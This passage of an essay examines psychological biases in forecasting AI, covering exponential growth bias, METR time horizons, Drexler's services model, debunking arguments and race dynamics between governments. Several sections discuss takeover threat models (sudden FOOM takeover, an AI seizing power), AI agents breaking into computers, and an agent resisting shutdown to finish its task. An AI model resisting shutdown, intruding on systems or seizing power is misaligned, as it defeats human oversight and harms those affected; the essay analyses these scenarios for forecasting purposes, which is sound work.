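The gap could also appear if the older group exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, the researchers used a survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 other Americans twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed, with 1 meaning no change. Agreement was 0.52 in that survey. In their own study, it was 0.51 between present and remembered personalities and 0.65 between present and predicted ones. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. But the survey used a different questionnaire,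 and Jarrett (2013) thought in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that researchers should have followed the same people from prediction to outcome.

A person can also expect to change without knowing how. Berreby reports an objection along these lines from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose a man has a 40% chance of changing each of five favourites, such as his favourite food and band, over the next decade. His best guess for each is that it will stay the same, so he predicts no changes. Yet he should expect two on average, and the chance of at least one is about 92%. Counting his predicted changes would make him look biased when he isn't.

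Quoidbach and his co-authors had partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", without asking in what ways. People still predicted less change than others remembered. This answers Ellenberg's kind of objection well, but it again relies on memory.

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used data on 2,390 Americans who rated their lives from 0 to 10, predicted their rating in ten years, and rated their lives again about nine years later. Of these people, 36% had changed more than they predicted, 26% had changed less, and 38% had changed by the amount they predicted.

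Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and found the illusion after all. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* with figures that show how both sides could be right. If we ignore direction, people predicted an average change of 0.82 points and experienced 0.97, so they expected too little change. If we count direction, they expected about a quarter of a point too much improvement. The average barely moved because many people became more satisfied with their lives and many became less satisfied.

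The gap between 0.82 and 0.97 may partly reflect measurement error. People seldom give exactly the same rating twice, even when nothing has changed, and this random error adds to the change researchers measure but not to the change people predict. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) gives some reason to suspect this. The study followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On most measures, the students changed more than they had predicted. The exception was a ten-question personality test, which had given more consistent results than the shorter test when other people took each test twice.

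Molouki and colleagues also found that people mostly failed to foresee getting worse. In the one-year group, students whose personality scores fell had expected a rise of almost 4 points out of 100, but their scores dropped by 12 on average. Students whose scores rose had expected a gain of nearly 8 points and gained 13 on average. Some of what looks like expecting no change may therefore be optimism.

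For forecasts about technology, the more important question is whether people expect too little change in everyone else. Jarrett raised the question in 2013 of what people would predict about others or about human culture in general, but none of these studies tested it.

### New machines in old households

In 1967 the American manufacturer Philco-Ford made a short film about family life in 1999. A woman shops for clothes from home on a screen, and her husband sees the bill on another. The film came close to predicting online shopping, but it kept the roles of husband and wife as they were in 1967. About 41% of American women had or were looking for paid work in 1967, and about 60% in 1999. In *The Jetsons*, a 1962 cartoon set a century later, the family has a flying car and a robot maid, but the father goes out to work and the mother stays at home.

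These pictures are weak evidence about how people forecast. They are popular today because they look quaint, and the same kind of selection makes famous failed predictions misleading. Their makers also had aims other than forecasting. Philco-Ford wanted to sell appliances to the families of 1967, and a comedy needs characters its audience will recognise. Much of what the pictures left unchanged has also lasted, since most people still cook at home and send their children to school.

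The predictions Wise studied are better evidence because he didn't choose them for being funny, but the evidence is mixed. People's weaker record on the effects of technologies would make sense if they pictured new machines in an unchanged society. But if they had generally assumed too little change, their predictions that things would stay the same should have failed unusually often, and they didn't.

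Forecasters can also assume too much social change. In a Social Science Research Council conversation with Jackson and Miller about failed predictions about the internet, Karpf, who studies media and politics, says he thinks people get the future wrong mainly because they ignore how those who already have power will respond and how the need to make money will shape an invention. Early enthusiasts, he says, thought unequal access to the internet would sort itself out, so they didn't think they had to deal with it. Unequal access lasted. Philco-Ford made the opposite mistake by keeping a social arrangement that was about to change. Telling forecasters to expect more social change would have helped Philco-Ford but made the enthusiasts' mistake worse.

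Jackson, who studies communication, adds that pessimists make similar errors. In 2010 the writer Malcolm Gladwell doubted that the internet could help bring about serious social change, and within months protesters in several Arab countries were using it in their uprisings. Western enthusiasts then credited the internet and overlooked decades of organising by activists, many of whom began long before they had internet access.

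### Growth in a straight line

Psychologists have much firmer evidence that people misjudge rates of change. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people numbers that grew exponentially, by the same factor each year, and asked them to extend the series to the tenth year. Exponential growth would have given about 22,000, but nine in ten people gave less than half of that.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that a simple formula describes such answers well. If a quantity multiplies by g at each step, people continue the series as though it multiplied by about g^β, where β is usually below 0.2. With β at 0.2, people would expect a quantity that doubles at each step to grow by about 15% a step instead of 100%, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. As the paper's title indicates, showing people more of the series doesn't help.

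A list of numbers doesn't prove that growth will continue at the same rate, so a participant who expected it to slow down was not necessarily making a mistake. Later experiments avoid this problem by telling people the growth rate, so that only the arithmetic is left, and the bias still appears. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that researchers have found the bias even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

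Researchers have found two ways to reduce the bias. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people did considerably better with series that shrank than with series that grew. One could therefore show population growth, for example, as a fall in land per person instead of a rise in people per square kilometre. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found that the bias was much smaller when they described growth by its doubling time ("doubles every three days") than by its rate ("grows 26% a day").

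Knowing about the bias is not enough to prevent it. In the experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, at least 83% of the people asked to estimate future cases expected others to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves.

People are even worse at judging what happens when growth slows. Participants in Schonger and Sele's study vastly underestimated the effect of moving from a high growth rate to a lower one, though less so when they worked with doubling times. A person can therefore underestimate both how far a trend will go if it continues and how much a slowdown would reduce that.

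### Extending a trend in AI

METR, which ran the trials of AI coding tools, also publishes the best-known trend in what AI can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for two hours, and a company might not accept a 50% failure rate.

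In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later fixed a problem that had raised the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR put the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is therefore about the highest value that deserves much trust.

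As a simplified example, suppose the horizon has just doubled from 6 to 12 hours in four months. The forecast for a year from now depends on what the forecaster holds fixed.

| What the forecaster assumes | Horizon after another year |
|---|---|
| The growth people typically imagined in the old experiments (β = 0.2) | 18 hours |
| A straight line, with 6 more hours every four months | 30 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 39 hours |
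| Doubling every four months | 96 hours |
| Doubling every three months | 192 hours |

Someone who extends the straight line expects AI to manage tasks that take less than a working week, while someone who expects the doubling to continue expects it to manage tasks of more than two weeks. METR's record over several years looks much more like repeated doubling, so doubling is the better starting point for forecasting the next year.

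But the second forecaster also projects the present, by assuming a fixed doubling time instead of a fixed number of hours gained. The doubling time has changed. METR estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and in January 2026 estimated it at 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated about four months. In the table, the result of doubling every seven months is closer to the straight-line result than to the result of doubling every four months, so the choice of doubling time can matter more than the choice between a curve and a line.

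The trend could slow because companies can't keep multiplying what they spend on chips forever, or it could speed up if AI helps with AI research. The past rate is less useful for predictions further ahead. If the horizon doubled every four months for five years, it would reach almost 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of one person's work. By then, either something extraordinary would have happened or the horizon would no longer be a useful measure.

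The tested remedies for exponential growth bias are easy to apply here. The first is to report doubling times, which METR already does. The second is to present the growth as a shrinking number, such as how many pieces a person must divide a 96-hour project into before AI can attempt each one. That number was 16 when the horizon was 6 hours and 8 when it was 12, and most people can see that 4, 2 and 1 come next. These remedies help people see where a steady rate leads, but they don't help them judge whether the rate will stay steady.

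### Picturing a mind like our own

People may also hold fixed their idea of what a mind is. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) argued that when people first thought about advanced AI they had no real examples, so they started from the intelligent beings they knew, "actors in the world like ourselves", and imagined a single AI with its own goals, which he calls "The AI". His explanation is that every intelligence we have known came from evolution, and animals that didn't try to survive left no descendants, so we "naturally expect intelligence bundled with intrinsic, foundational drives" (quoted in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*).

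Drexler proposed starting instead from how people build and use AI. Developers make systems that perform particular tasks. He calls these systems services, and some of them can develop new services. Together, services could eventually do everything that people expect of a superintelligence, without anyone building a single artificial being. His example is an excellent translation system, which would need extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives but would only translate text.

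Many present systems do much more than that. Programmers now give whole projects to tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which plan the work, write and run the software, and correct their own mistakes. AI agents have also broken into other organisations' computers. If Drexler was predicting that AI would remain a set of passive tools, he was wrong.

He wasn't predicting that. In the same talk he called a system an agent if it plans, pursues goals and interacts with the world, and said that many useful services, including driverless cars, would be agents. He expected them to have limited tasks while people still made the larger decisions. Even in war, he thought, leaders would want AI to offer them a choice of strategies, because they wouldn't want to give up power and strategy moves slowly enough for them to choose. This assumes that the pace of decision-making will stay as it is today.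 Scharre's worry about a race in speed calls that assumption into question, though he had battlefield decisions in mind rather than strategy. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, which is sympathetic to him, lists the circumstances in which people would want agents among the questions he says little about.

An AI agent may work for hours towards a goal without fear, pride or any wish to survive, so someone who expects it to want revenge is probably imagining a human being. But someone might also predict that the agent will resist being switched off because it can't finish its task if it is off. That prediction may be wrong, but calling it anthropomorphic doesn't show that it is, because the prediction is based on the agent having a goal rather than on human nature.

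Drexler's account of where people's expectations come from is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it. People who imagine future AI as a better search engine may also be projecting from the software they grew up with.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as earlier inventions did, and that people can keep control of it as a tool without drastic new policies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, quotes the essay at length and disputes most of it. Each side could accuse the other of projecting the present, since Narayanan and Kapoor assume that society will adopt AI at a familiar pace, while their critic assumes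 that AI will keep improving until it can do nearly all human work.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence on adoption. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They estimate that this raised productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. The critic objects that such surveys miss businesses that build AI into their own software, and compares AI with smartphones and social media, which spread in years rather than decades. The survey is also old, and AI companies' revenue has grown rapidly since then, which suggests that people and companies now use AI much more. Even so, the critic concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable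 by 2035.

Their assumptions about human ability have held up less well. They accept that computers beat people at chess because of speed, but they think that in many other areas people already perform about as well as the unpredictability of the world allows. The critic says the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will. People were evidently not near the limit in persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

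Narayanan and Kapoor also say that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. The critic replies that this is true only because of how they define the comparison, since any improvement in the AI also improves the team. Comparing the team with the AI alone would test whether the person adds anything. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted chess teams of people and computers, and for years these teams were said to beat the best computers. By about 2013, according to the critic, the human partner had become useless. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the same may not happen in management or medicine, but the example shows that a division of labour can succeed for years and then stop working.

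Recent progress supports the critic's own assumption that AI will go on to replace almost all human labour, but little else does. In the reply, the critic asks readers to "extrapolate further" and imagine cheap energy, AI that can replace human intelligence and robots that can do any physical job. If all of that arrives, most jobs may well disappear, but the extrapolation assumes much of what the two sides dispute. The critic also claims that every earlier technology complemented human thinking and that AI is the first to imitate it. That is too strong, because electronic computers replaced many people who did calculations for a living.

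Both sides appeal to history, but it can't settle the argument. The critic says that Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than past ones, and quotes the Roman poet Lucretius on the man who thinks a small river is huge because he has never seen a larger one. This is a fair warning against projecting the present, but people could also use it to defend any claim that a new machine will change everything, including the interwar claims about the bomber.

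In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) suggests tests for whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies. One is whether simple trends continue to predict AI's performance. But if METR's time horizon doubled on schedule for another five years, AI would pass this test and might still leave people with very little to do. Another test is whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. This is closer to what Narayanan, Kapoor and their critic disagree about, though it doesn't cover the possibility that AI overwhelms these institutions gradually, over five or ten years.

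## When a charge of bias counts against a prediction about AI

In arguments about AI, including whether it is a normal technology, each side can accuse the other of bias, usually to get listeners to take the other side's prediction less seriously. Sometimes listeners should, but there is a limit to how far an accusation of bias can lower a sensible estimate.

Philosophers call the reasoning behind a charge of bias a debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, a psychology paper, gives the example of someone who believes that sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learns that they have a virus that makes people believe this. They would believe it whether or not it was true, so their belief is no longer a reason to think sunlight is extremely dangerous. To find out whether it is, they would need other evidence, such as rates of skin cancer.

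Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, was mainly interested in moral beliefs, but the form he describes also fits predictions:

1. Some cause explains why people believe a claim.
2. That cause would have led them to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. Their belief is therefore unjustified.

Confidence in a prediction comes in degrees, so it is more useful to treat the belief as weak evidence, and anyone who relied on it should become less confident.

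### How far an estimate should fall

Suppose that a reader gives a 20% chance to the claim that AI will be doing most office work by 2035. She then learns that a researcher she respects believes it. How far she should raise her estimate depends on how much more likely the researcher would be to believe the claim if it were true. If a is the chance that he would believe a true claim and b is the chance that he would believe a false one, Bayes' rule gives

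new estimate = 0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b)

| The researcher | Chance he believes it if true (a) | Chance he believes it if false (b) | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges such claims well | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Leans towards believing them | 0.9 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Believes them regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |

If she first took him for a good judge and then discovers that he leans towards such claims, her estimate should fall from 50% to about 24%. It should not fall below the 20% she started with unless he is more likely to believe false claims than true ones, which would be an unusual bias. Someone who says "he's biased, so it won't happen" has therefore gone too far. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" for the same reason, since showing that people have no good reason to believe something doesn't show that it is false.

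The reader may be unsure whether the researcher is biased. If she thought there was an even chance of this before learning what he believes, her estimate should be 32%. This is below 37%, the midpoint of 50% and 24%, because a biased person is more likely to hold the belief, so learning that he holds it makes it more likely that he is biased.

The accusation of bias doesn't weaken other evidence unless the same bias influenced how someone chose or measured it. Suppose she also knows of a trend in test results, unaffected by that bias, that would be three times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. The trend triples the odds, which raises her estimate from 24% to 49% if the researcher is biased and from 50% to 75% if he isn't.

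Agreement among biased people doesn't add much either. Three good judges who reached their views independently would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 94%, but three people who lean towards the claim would raise it to only 35%, and by less if they got the idea from each other. Disbelief from someone who leans towards such claims is stronger evidence than belief. On the table's figures, such disbelief should lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 8%. The head of an AI company who says that progress has stalled is therefore more informative than one who says that it is speeding up.

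### Causes that matter and causes that don't

Every belief has a cause, so naming the cause is not enough to discredit the belief. Kahane discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this is right, the disease may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had other reasons to believe. Similarly, Einstein might never have developed the theory of relativity if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt the theory. Someone who alleges bias has to show that the cause prevented the evidence from affecting the belief. Vavova likewise argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that learning about such an influence is sometimes, but not always, a reason to doubt the belief.

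*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to mood, and his own worry about human extinction to being "mildly depressed". If his mood is the whole explanation, his worry is weak evidence about AI. But he has also given reasons for his worry, and someone able to assess those reasons can judge them without knowing his mood.

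Most people can't assess the arguments behind predictions about AI, so they have to decide how far to trust the experts. A charge of bias therefore matters more to them than to a computer scientist. But such a charge is also a convenient way to ignore disagreement. *Debunking Biased Thinkers* (Ballantyne, 2015) describes how the philosopher Hilary Putnam kept his political views despite disagreeing with his colleague Robert Nozick, partly because he thought non-rational forces had swayed Nozick. If Putnam was right about this, he was entitled to give Nozick's opinion less weight, but he still had to answer Nozick's arguments.

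### Sudden takeover and the fear of upstarts

Some people expect one AI system to improve itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world, an event they call FOOM. In *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios*, Vinding suggests two reasons why this might seem more likely than it is. First, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that humans evolved in egalitarian groups that watched for anyone trying to dominate the rest. People may therefore be quick to imagine an AI as an upstart. Second, Joseph Henrich, who studies culture and human evolution, thinks that people in Western societies give individuals too much credit for inventions. Someone who thinks that lone geniuses drive progress may find it easy to imagine a lone machine doing so.

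Both suggestions are plausible, but Vinding offers no evidence that either bias affects what people expect of AI. Researchers could test the idea about individualism by comparing forecasts from Western and East Asian AI researchers with similar training. If he is right, the Western researchers should give a sudden takeover a higher probability. Everyone is supposed to fear upstarts, so the effect of that fear is harder to test, and it can't explain why some people expect a sudden takeover and many others don't.

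This alertness to upstarts may also have been useful, since some people did try to seize power. It would still be a poor guide to machines if anything that looks like a powerful individual triggers it. Even if both biases are real and strong, the arithmetic above still applies. They would be a reason to give less weight to other people's belief in sudden takeover and to one's own feeling that it is likely, but not a reason to think takeover less likely than one did before considering those opinions.

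Vinding accepts this limit. He says these biases are only a reason to re-examine the prediction of a sudden takeover and be somewhat more sceptical of it, and that it would be a mistake to dismiss it because of them. His best argument is that innovation usually comes from many small contributions, and that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. This would count against a sudden takeover even if nobody had either bias. A defender of the prediction could reply that a company can run thousands of copies of one AI system, which might share discoveries as a network of human inventors does. To settle that disagreement, people would have to study how AI systems work together rather than the psychology of the people arguing.

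### Two hundred biases to choose from

Researchers have named more than 200 biases, according to Davies and Roy-Stang. With that many, an accuser can find one to fit almost any prediction. In a chapter on how people judge global risks, Yudkowsky (2008), a writer best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, cautioned that any uncomfortable truth will look like the product of some psychological error.

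In an experiment on combined probabilities, participants read a description of a woman named Linda that made her sound like a feminist. Asked to rank statements about her by likelihood, 85% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That ranking must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a later replication, 58% made the same mistake. A detailed story about how AI destroys humanity could likewise seem more likely than it is, because each added detail makes the story more convincing but less probable.

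People also make the opposite mistake, underestimating the chance that at least one of several events will happen. In the marble experiment that Tversky and Kahneman cite, people preferred the bet on seven reds in a row to a bet on at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second wins 52%. Yudkowsky argues that human extinction is like drawing at least one red marble, since any one of several dangers could cause it, including some that nobody has thought of.

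If an AI catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, its probability is 33%. If any of ten independent dangers could cause it, each with a 5% chance, its probability is 40%. People tend to guess too high in the five-step case and too low in the ten-danger case. Someone who thinks others exaggerate the danger can cite the Linda experiment, and someone who thinks others neglect it can cite the marble experiment. The experiments are sound, but they don't show which case AI resembles.

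Many of the biases Yudkowsky lists would make people underrate global risks, which suits his own views. For example, he suggests that people may see nobody else reacting to a danger and conclude that there isn't one. But he also includes biases that could make people too alarmed, such as the pull of detailed stories and of films. He also admits that he once gave a 90% chance that artificial intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. By 2008 this seemed to him "complete gibberish", because he couldn't say where the numbers had come from.

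Yudkowsky advises refuting someone's factual errors before accusing them of a psychological one. Only astronomy and the historical record can show how often asteroids hit the Earth, whether or not a reader calls a novel about an asteroid strike naive and apocalyptic. He then asks why psychology should matter if there are no factual errors. Psychology matters to anyone who can't check the facts, because bias can make an expert unreliable.

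Davies and Roy-Stang extend his list and apply it to AI. They chose biases that seemed relevant, then dropped those with weak evidence or no convincing connection to AI. They reviewed existing experiments but ran none themselves. Several of the biases could work in either direction. People may overestimate the danger of AI after repeatedly seeing headlines about AI doom, or underestimate it after repeatedly hearing companies call their products safe. Davies and Roy-Stang drew no general conclusion about optimism and pessimism, because the evidence varied too much between people and situations. Their list is therefore a set of hypotheses, and they suggest ways to test some of them. For example, people could play a game with AI partners that obey 100%, 90% or 80% of their instructions, then rate how much control they had.

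Other well-studied biases might lead developers to trust their own systems too much. In more than 200 experiments, psychologists found that people tend to like things better after seeing them repeatedly, and a developer may see the same system every day for a year. Software teams also tend to persist with a failing approach after putting a lot of work into it. But developers know their system better than outsiders do, so their confidence may be partly justified. Finding that most developers think their system is safer than average would not be enough to show bias either, because Harris and Hahn showed that such comparisons can look optimistic even when nobody is biased.

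### Accusations from both camps

Fisher and Severini divide people who write about the future of AI into "transformationalists", who think AI will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two groups disagree mainly about three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technology will keep advancing exponentially.

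People who disagree about the future of AI often explain away each other's beliefs. Critics of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that humans and machines will merge in the 2040s, have often said that his argument is religious. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that academics were too sceptical to take Kurzweil's kind of prediction seriously. People who agree that AI will be important also do this to each other. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that those who warn about its dangers are either naive or executives who want regulation to keep competitors out. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since he invests in AI companies.

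Each camp can also point to a failed forecast by the other. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, and eventually predicted that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who thinks growth usually levels off, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72%. By early 2025 about 92% of Americans were online, though Modis had said his figure was only a rough illustration. Adams expected growth to continue too long and Modis expected it to stop too soon, so neither failure shows that one camp is more biased than the other.

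Who joins a field can also affect what its experts believe. Kahane gives an example from philosophy. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and philosophers mostly agree that they wouldn't plug in. Many undergraduates would, but few of them go on to become philosophers. Similarly, people who expect AI to change the world may be more likely to study it, while people who find it overhyped may prefer to work on something else. Those who expect large changes may also be more likely to answer surveys about when they will happen. Fisher and Severini note that in surveys used in a 2014 book on superintelligence, about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the people conducting the surveys. The response rate in the latest of these surveys was 31%.

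A reader who accepts the charges of bias against both camps should give less weight to what either believes. She then stays close to her original estimate and needs better evidence, such as scored forecasts or measurements of what AI can do. Bias in both camps doesn't show that the truth lies halfway between them.

Fisher and Severini think that the transformationalists have more to prove, because they must be right about all three questions. This is a good objection to someone who calls the transformation inevitable. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, there would be only a 51% chance that all three were right, though that is far too high to justify confident scepticism. The requirement about exponential progress is also too strict, since progress could slow after AI became good enough to do most jobs.

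### How each tendency could affect four judgements

War framing, optimism and projecting the present could each distort judgements about when advanced AI will arrive, how much good it will do, how likely a catastrophe is, and whether rival countries can cooperate. In the table, "shown" means that researchers have measured the error in the setting named, and "conjectured" means that nobody has.

| | Arrival | Benefits | Catastrophe | Cooperation |
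|---|---|---|---|---|
| **War framing** | A rival seems closer to success than it is (conjectured) | One country's gain looks like another's loss (shown for ordinary purchases) | War gets too much attention and accidents too little (conjectured, though the bomber forecasts are a precedent) | Looks less promising than it is (shown for peace offers) |
| **Optimism** | Too soon (shown for people's own projects) | Too large (shown for early-2025 AI coding tools) | Looks less likely, especially from one's own system (conjectured) | Could seem easier, or unnecessary because one expects to win (conjectured) |
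| **Projecting the present** | Too late if people imagine steady growth (shown for series of numbers), too soon if they extend a fast trend that then slows (conjectured) | Could be too large or too small (conjectured) | Looks less likely, because life has been normal so far (shown for disaster warnings) | Seems as easy or hard as it is today (conjectured) |

Only the trial of coding tools measured an error about AI itself, and those tools are now out of date. Applying any of the other results to advanced AI is conjecture, even where the original experiment was good.

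The scored forecasts are a better guide to arrival dates than psychology, because some of these errors could cancel out. Most groups of forecasters expected recent progress on AI benchmarks to come later than it did, while company leaders expected it sooner. A reader should therefore correct for who made a forecast before considering which bias they had.

Estimates of catastrophe are harder to correct because there is no record to compare them with. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a review of how military planners use stories about AI, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that frightening scenarios can make people treat a possible event as probable, and that vivid details make a story seem more likely. They cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who found it telling that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios RAND produced in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such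 an attack was very unlikely. In her view, planning for one helped to put missiles on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely. But RAND's analysts may have judged the odds correctly and studied surprise attacks because those would do the most damage, which can be a good reason to prepare for something unlikely.

A strange scenario can also make a broader danger look silly. Montgomery and Nelson call it extraordinarily implausible that an AI built to make paperclips would exterminate humanity in a fight over resources, and they worry that this story distracts from more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. The paperclip story is one way an AI could seize power, so it must be less likely than the general danger, and rejecting it rules out very little of that danger.

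Fear can lead people to overestimate a risk, but normalcy bias, the tendency to expect life to go on as usual despite warnings, can lead them to underestimate it. Davies and Roy-Stang describe evidence that people take time to change their minds even when they receive disaster warnings and evacuation orders. They suggest that the same habit may lead people to underestimate how much AI will change their lives.

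The evidence on cooperation comes mostly from people judging peace offers and ordinary bargains. The 2018 American survey about AI gives some reason to doubt that this evidence applies to AI, since people who wanted more military AI were about as keen to work with China as everyone else. Montgomery and Nelson warn against assuming that an adversary will adopt AI completely and without mistakes. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly and sometimes fail, and people who remember this about their own country's forces may forget it about a rival's.

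### Distrusting a rival and trusting oneself

Two modest errors can change a decision when neither would do so alone. Suppose that a government is deciding whether to hurry its AI programme. It counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and a rival's victory as a loss of 40. If it holds back, the rival will win with probability q. Hurrying would halve that probability but add c to the chance of a catastrophe. The net gain from hurrying is then

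(½ × q × 40) − (c × 100)

| The government's estimates | Chance the rival wins (q) | Added chance of catastrophe (c) | Net gain from hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30% | 12% | −6 |
| Too pessimistic about the rival | 50% | 12% | −2 |
| Too optimistic about its own control | 30% | 8% | −2 |
| Both errors | 50% | 8% | +2 |

With accurate estimates, the government should hold back. It would still hold back if it exaggerated only the threat from its rival, or only its ability to control its own AI. If it exaggerated both, it would hurry. An adviser who checked each error separately would find that neither changed the decision, and would miss their combined effect.

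The two errors may also reinforce each other. People tend to overestimate their control over events, even those that depend on chance. Davies and Roy-Stang cite evidence that this illusion of control is stronger in stressful and competitive situations, and suggest that developers racing to release a product may be especially prone to it. If so, a government that exaggerates a rival's progress could create the pressure that makes its own developers overconfident. That pressure would also leave them less time for tests that might correct their overconfidence. This is conjecture, because nobody has measured the illusion among developers who believe they are in a race.

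The rival may also respond. Fisher and Severini argue that if advanced AI becomes inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. In the example, the accurate value of q was 30%, but if the rival sees the government hurrying and hurries too, q may rise to 50% after all. The government would then seem to have been right about its rival, although its own decision had changed what the rival did.

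A government could also make the opposite pair of errors. Suppose the accurate figures are 50% and 8%, so hurrying would bring a gain of 2. A government that trusted its rival too much and its own engineers too little might estimate 30% and 12%, and hold back when it should have hurried. So the fact that leaders distrust a rival and trust their own engineers doesn't show that they are biased. To show that, we would need evidence about the rival's plans and the results of safety tests.

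### Checks that a reader can run

Learning about a bias is seldom enough to correct it. Davies and Roy-Stang report that people who know about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number they hear, are still affected by it. Yudkowsky thinks such knowledge can even do harm. A person who learns that experts are overconfident may use this only against experts they dislike, and end up more stubborn. A better approach is to apply a definite procedure to welcome and unwelcome predictions alike.

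Reversing the frame means describing the same situation from the other side and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, an American reader who believes "China wants to lead the world in AI, so nothing will persuade it to slow down" could swap the countries and get "The United States has announced that it is racing for global dominance, so nothing will persuade it to slow down." A reader who objects that American policy depends on elections, lobbying and accidents should ask whether China's government also has internal disagreements that could change its policy. The countries may really be different, but the reader would then have to say how.

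The method also works on numerical forecasts. A person who gives a 60% chance that advanced AI will arrive by 2040 should give a 40% chance that it won't. Asking both questions a few days apart would show whether they do. The machine-learning researchers who gave such different dates for automating "tasks" and "occupations" would have failed a test of this kind, although none of them answered both questions.

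Reversal is good at exposing a framing effect, but there is little evidence that it removes one. In a well-known experiment about a disease threatening 600 people, 72% chose a treatment when they read that it would save 200, but only 22% chose it when they read that 400 would die. The two descriptions mean the same thing, so people's choices depended on the wording. But someone who notices that their answer has changed still has to decide which answer to keep. Davies and Roy-Stang looked for a remedy for framing effects and didn't find one.

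The evidence is better for considering the opposite, which means listing reasons why one's first answer could be wrong. Davies and Roy-Stang describe an experiment in which people who learned to think of reasons why an anchor was irrelevant to the question became less prone to anchoring. In their example, someone asked whether artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2050 guesses 2081, but would have guessed 2200 if nobody had mentioned 2050. That person could ask what 2050 has to do with the answer and write down what would have to happen for AI to arrive much sooner or much later. Explaining how events could have turned out differently also reduces hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the result all along. Neither result comes from an experiment about AI, and people may find it harder to argue against a belief about AI that matters to their career or their politics.

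A reader can also widen their range of dates. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 2% of the ranges should have missed the answer, but 34% did. After the researchers told participants how they had done and explained the problem at length, the figure fell to 19%, so people were still far too confident. Someone who is 98% sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2030 and 2045 should probably choose a much wider range and then widen it again.

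People judge detailed scenarios better when they consult others and have a reason to be accurate. In the replication of the Linda experiment, a small payment for the right answer cut the error rate from 58% to 33%. Among people who could consult two others, it was 17%. A group can catch this mistake because one person who sees the logic can explain it to the rest. No one can prove when advanced AI will arrive, so a group discussing the date may share the same error. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that people write down their own view before they hear anyone else's.

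Planners who use stories about the future should compare several, but Montgomery and Nelson warn that people often fix on one. A written record is harder to ignore, and in laboratory research, participants who saw a list of their own earlier reasoning showed less hindsight bias.
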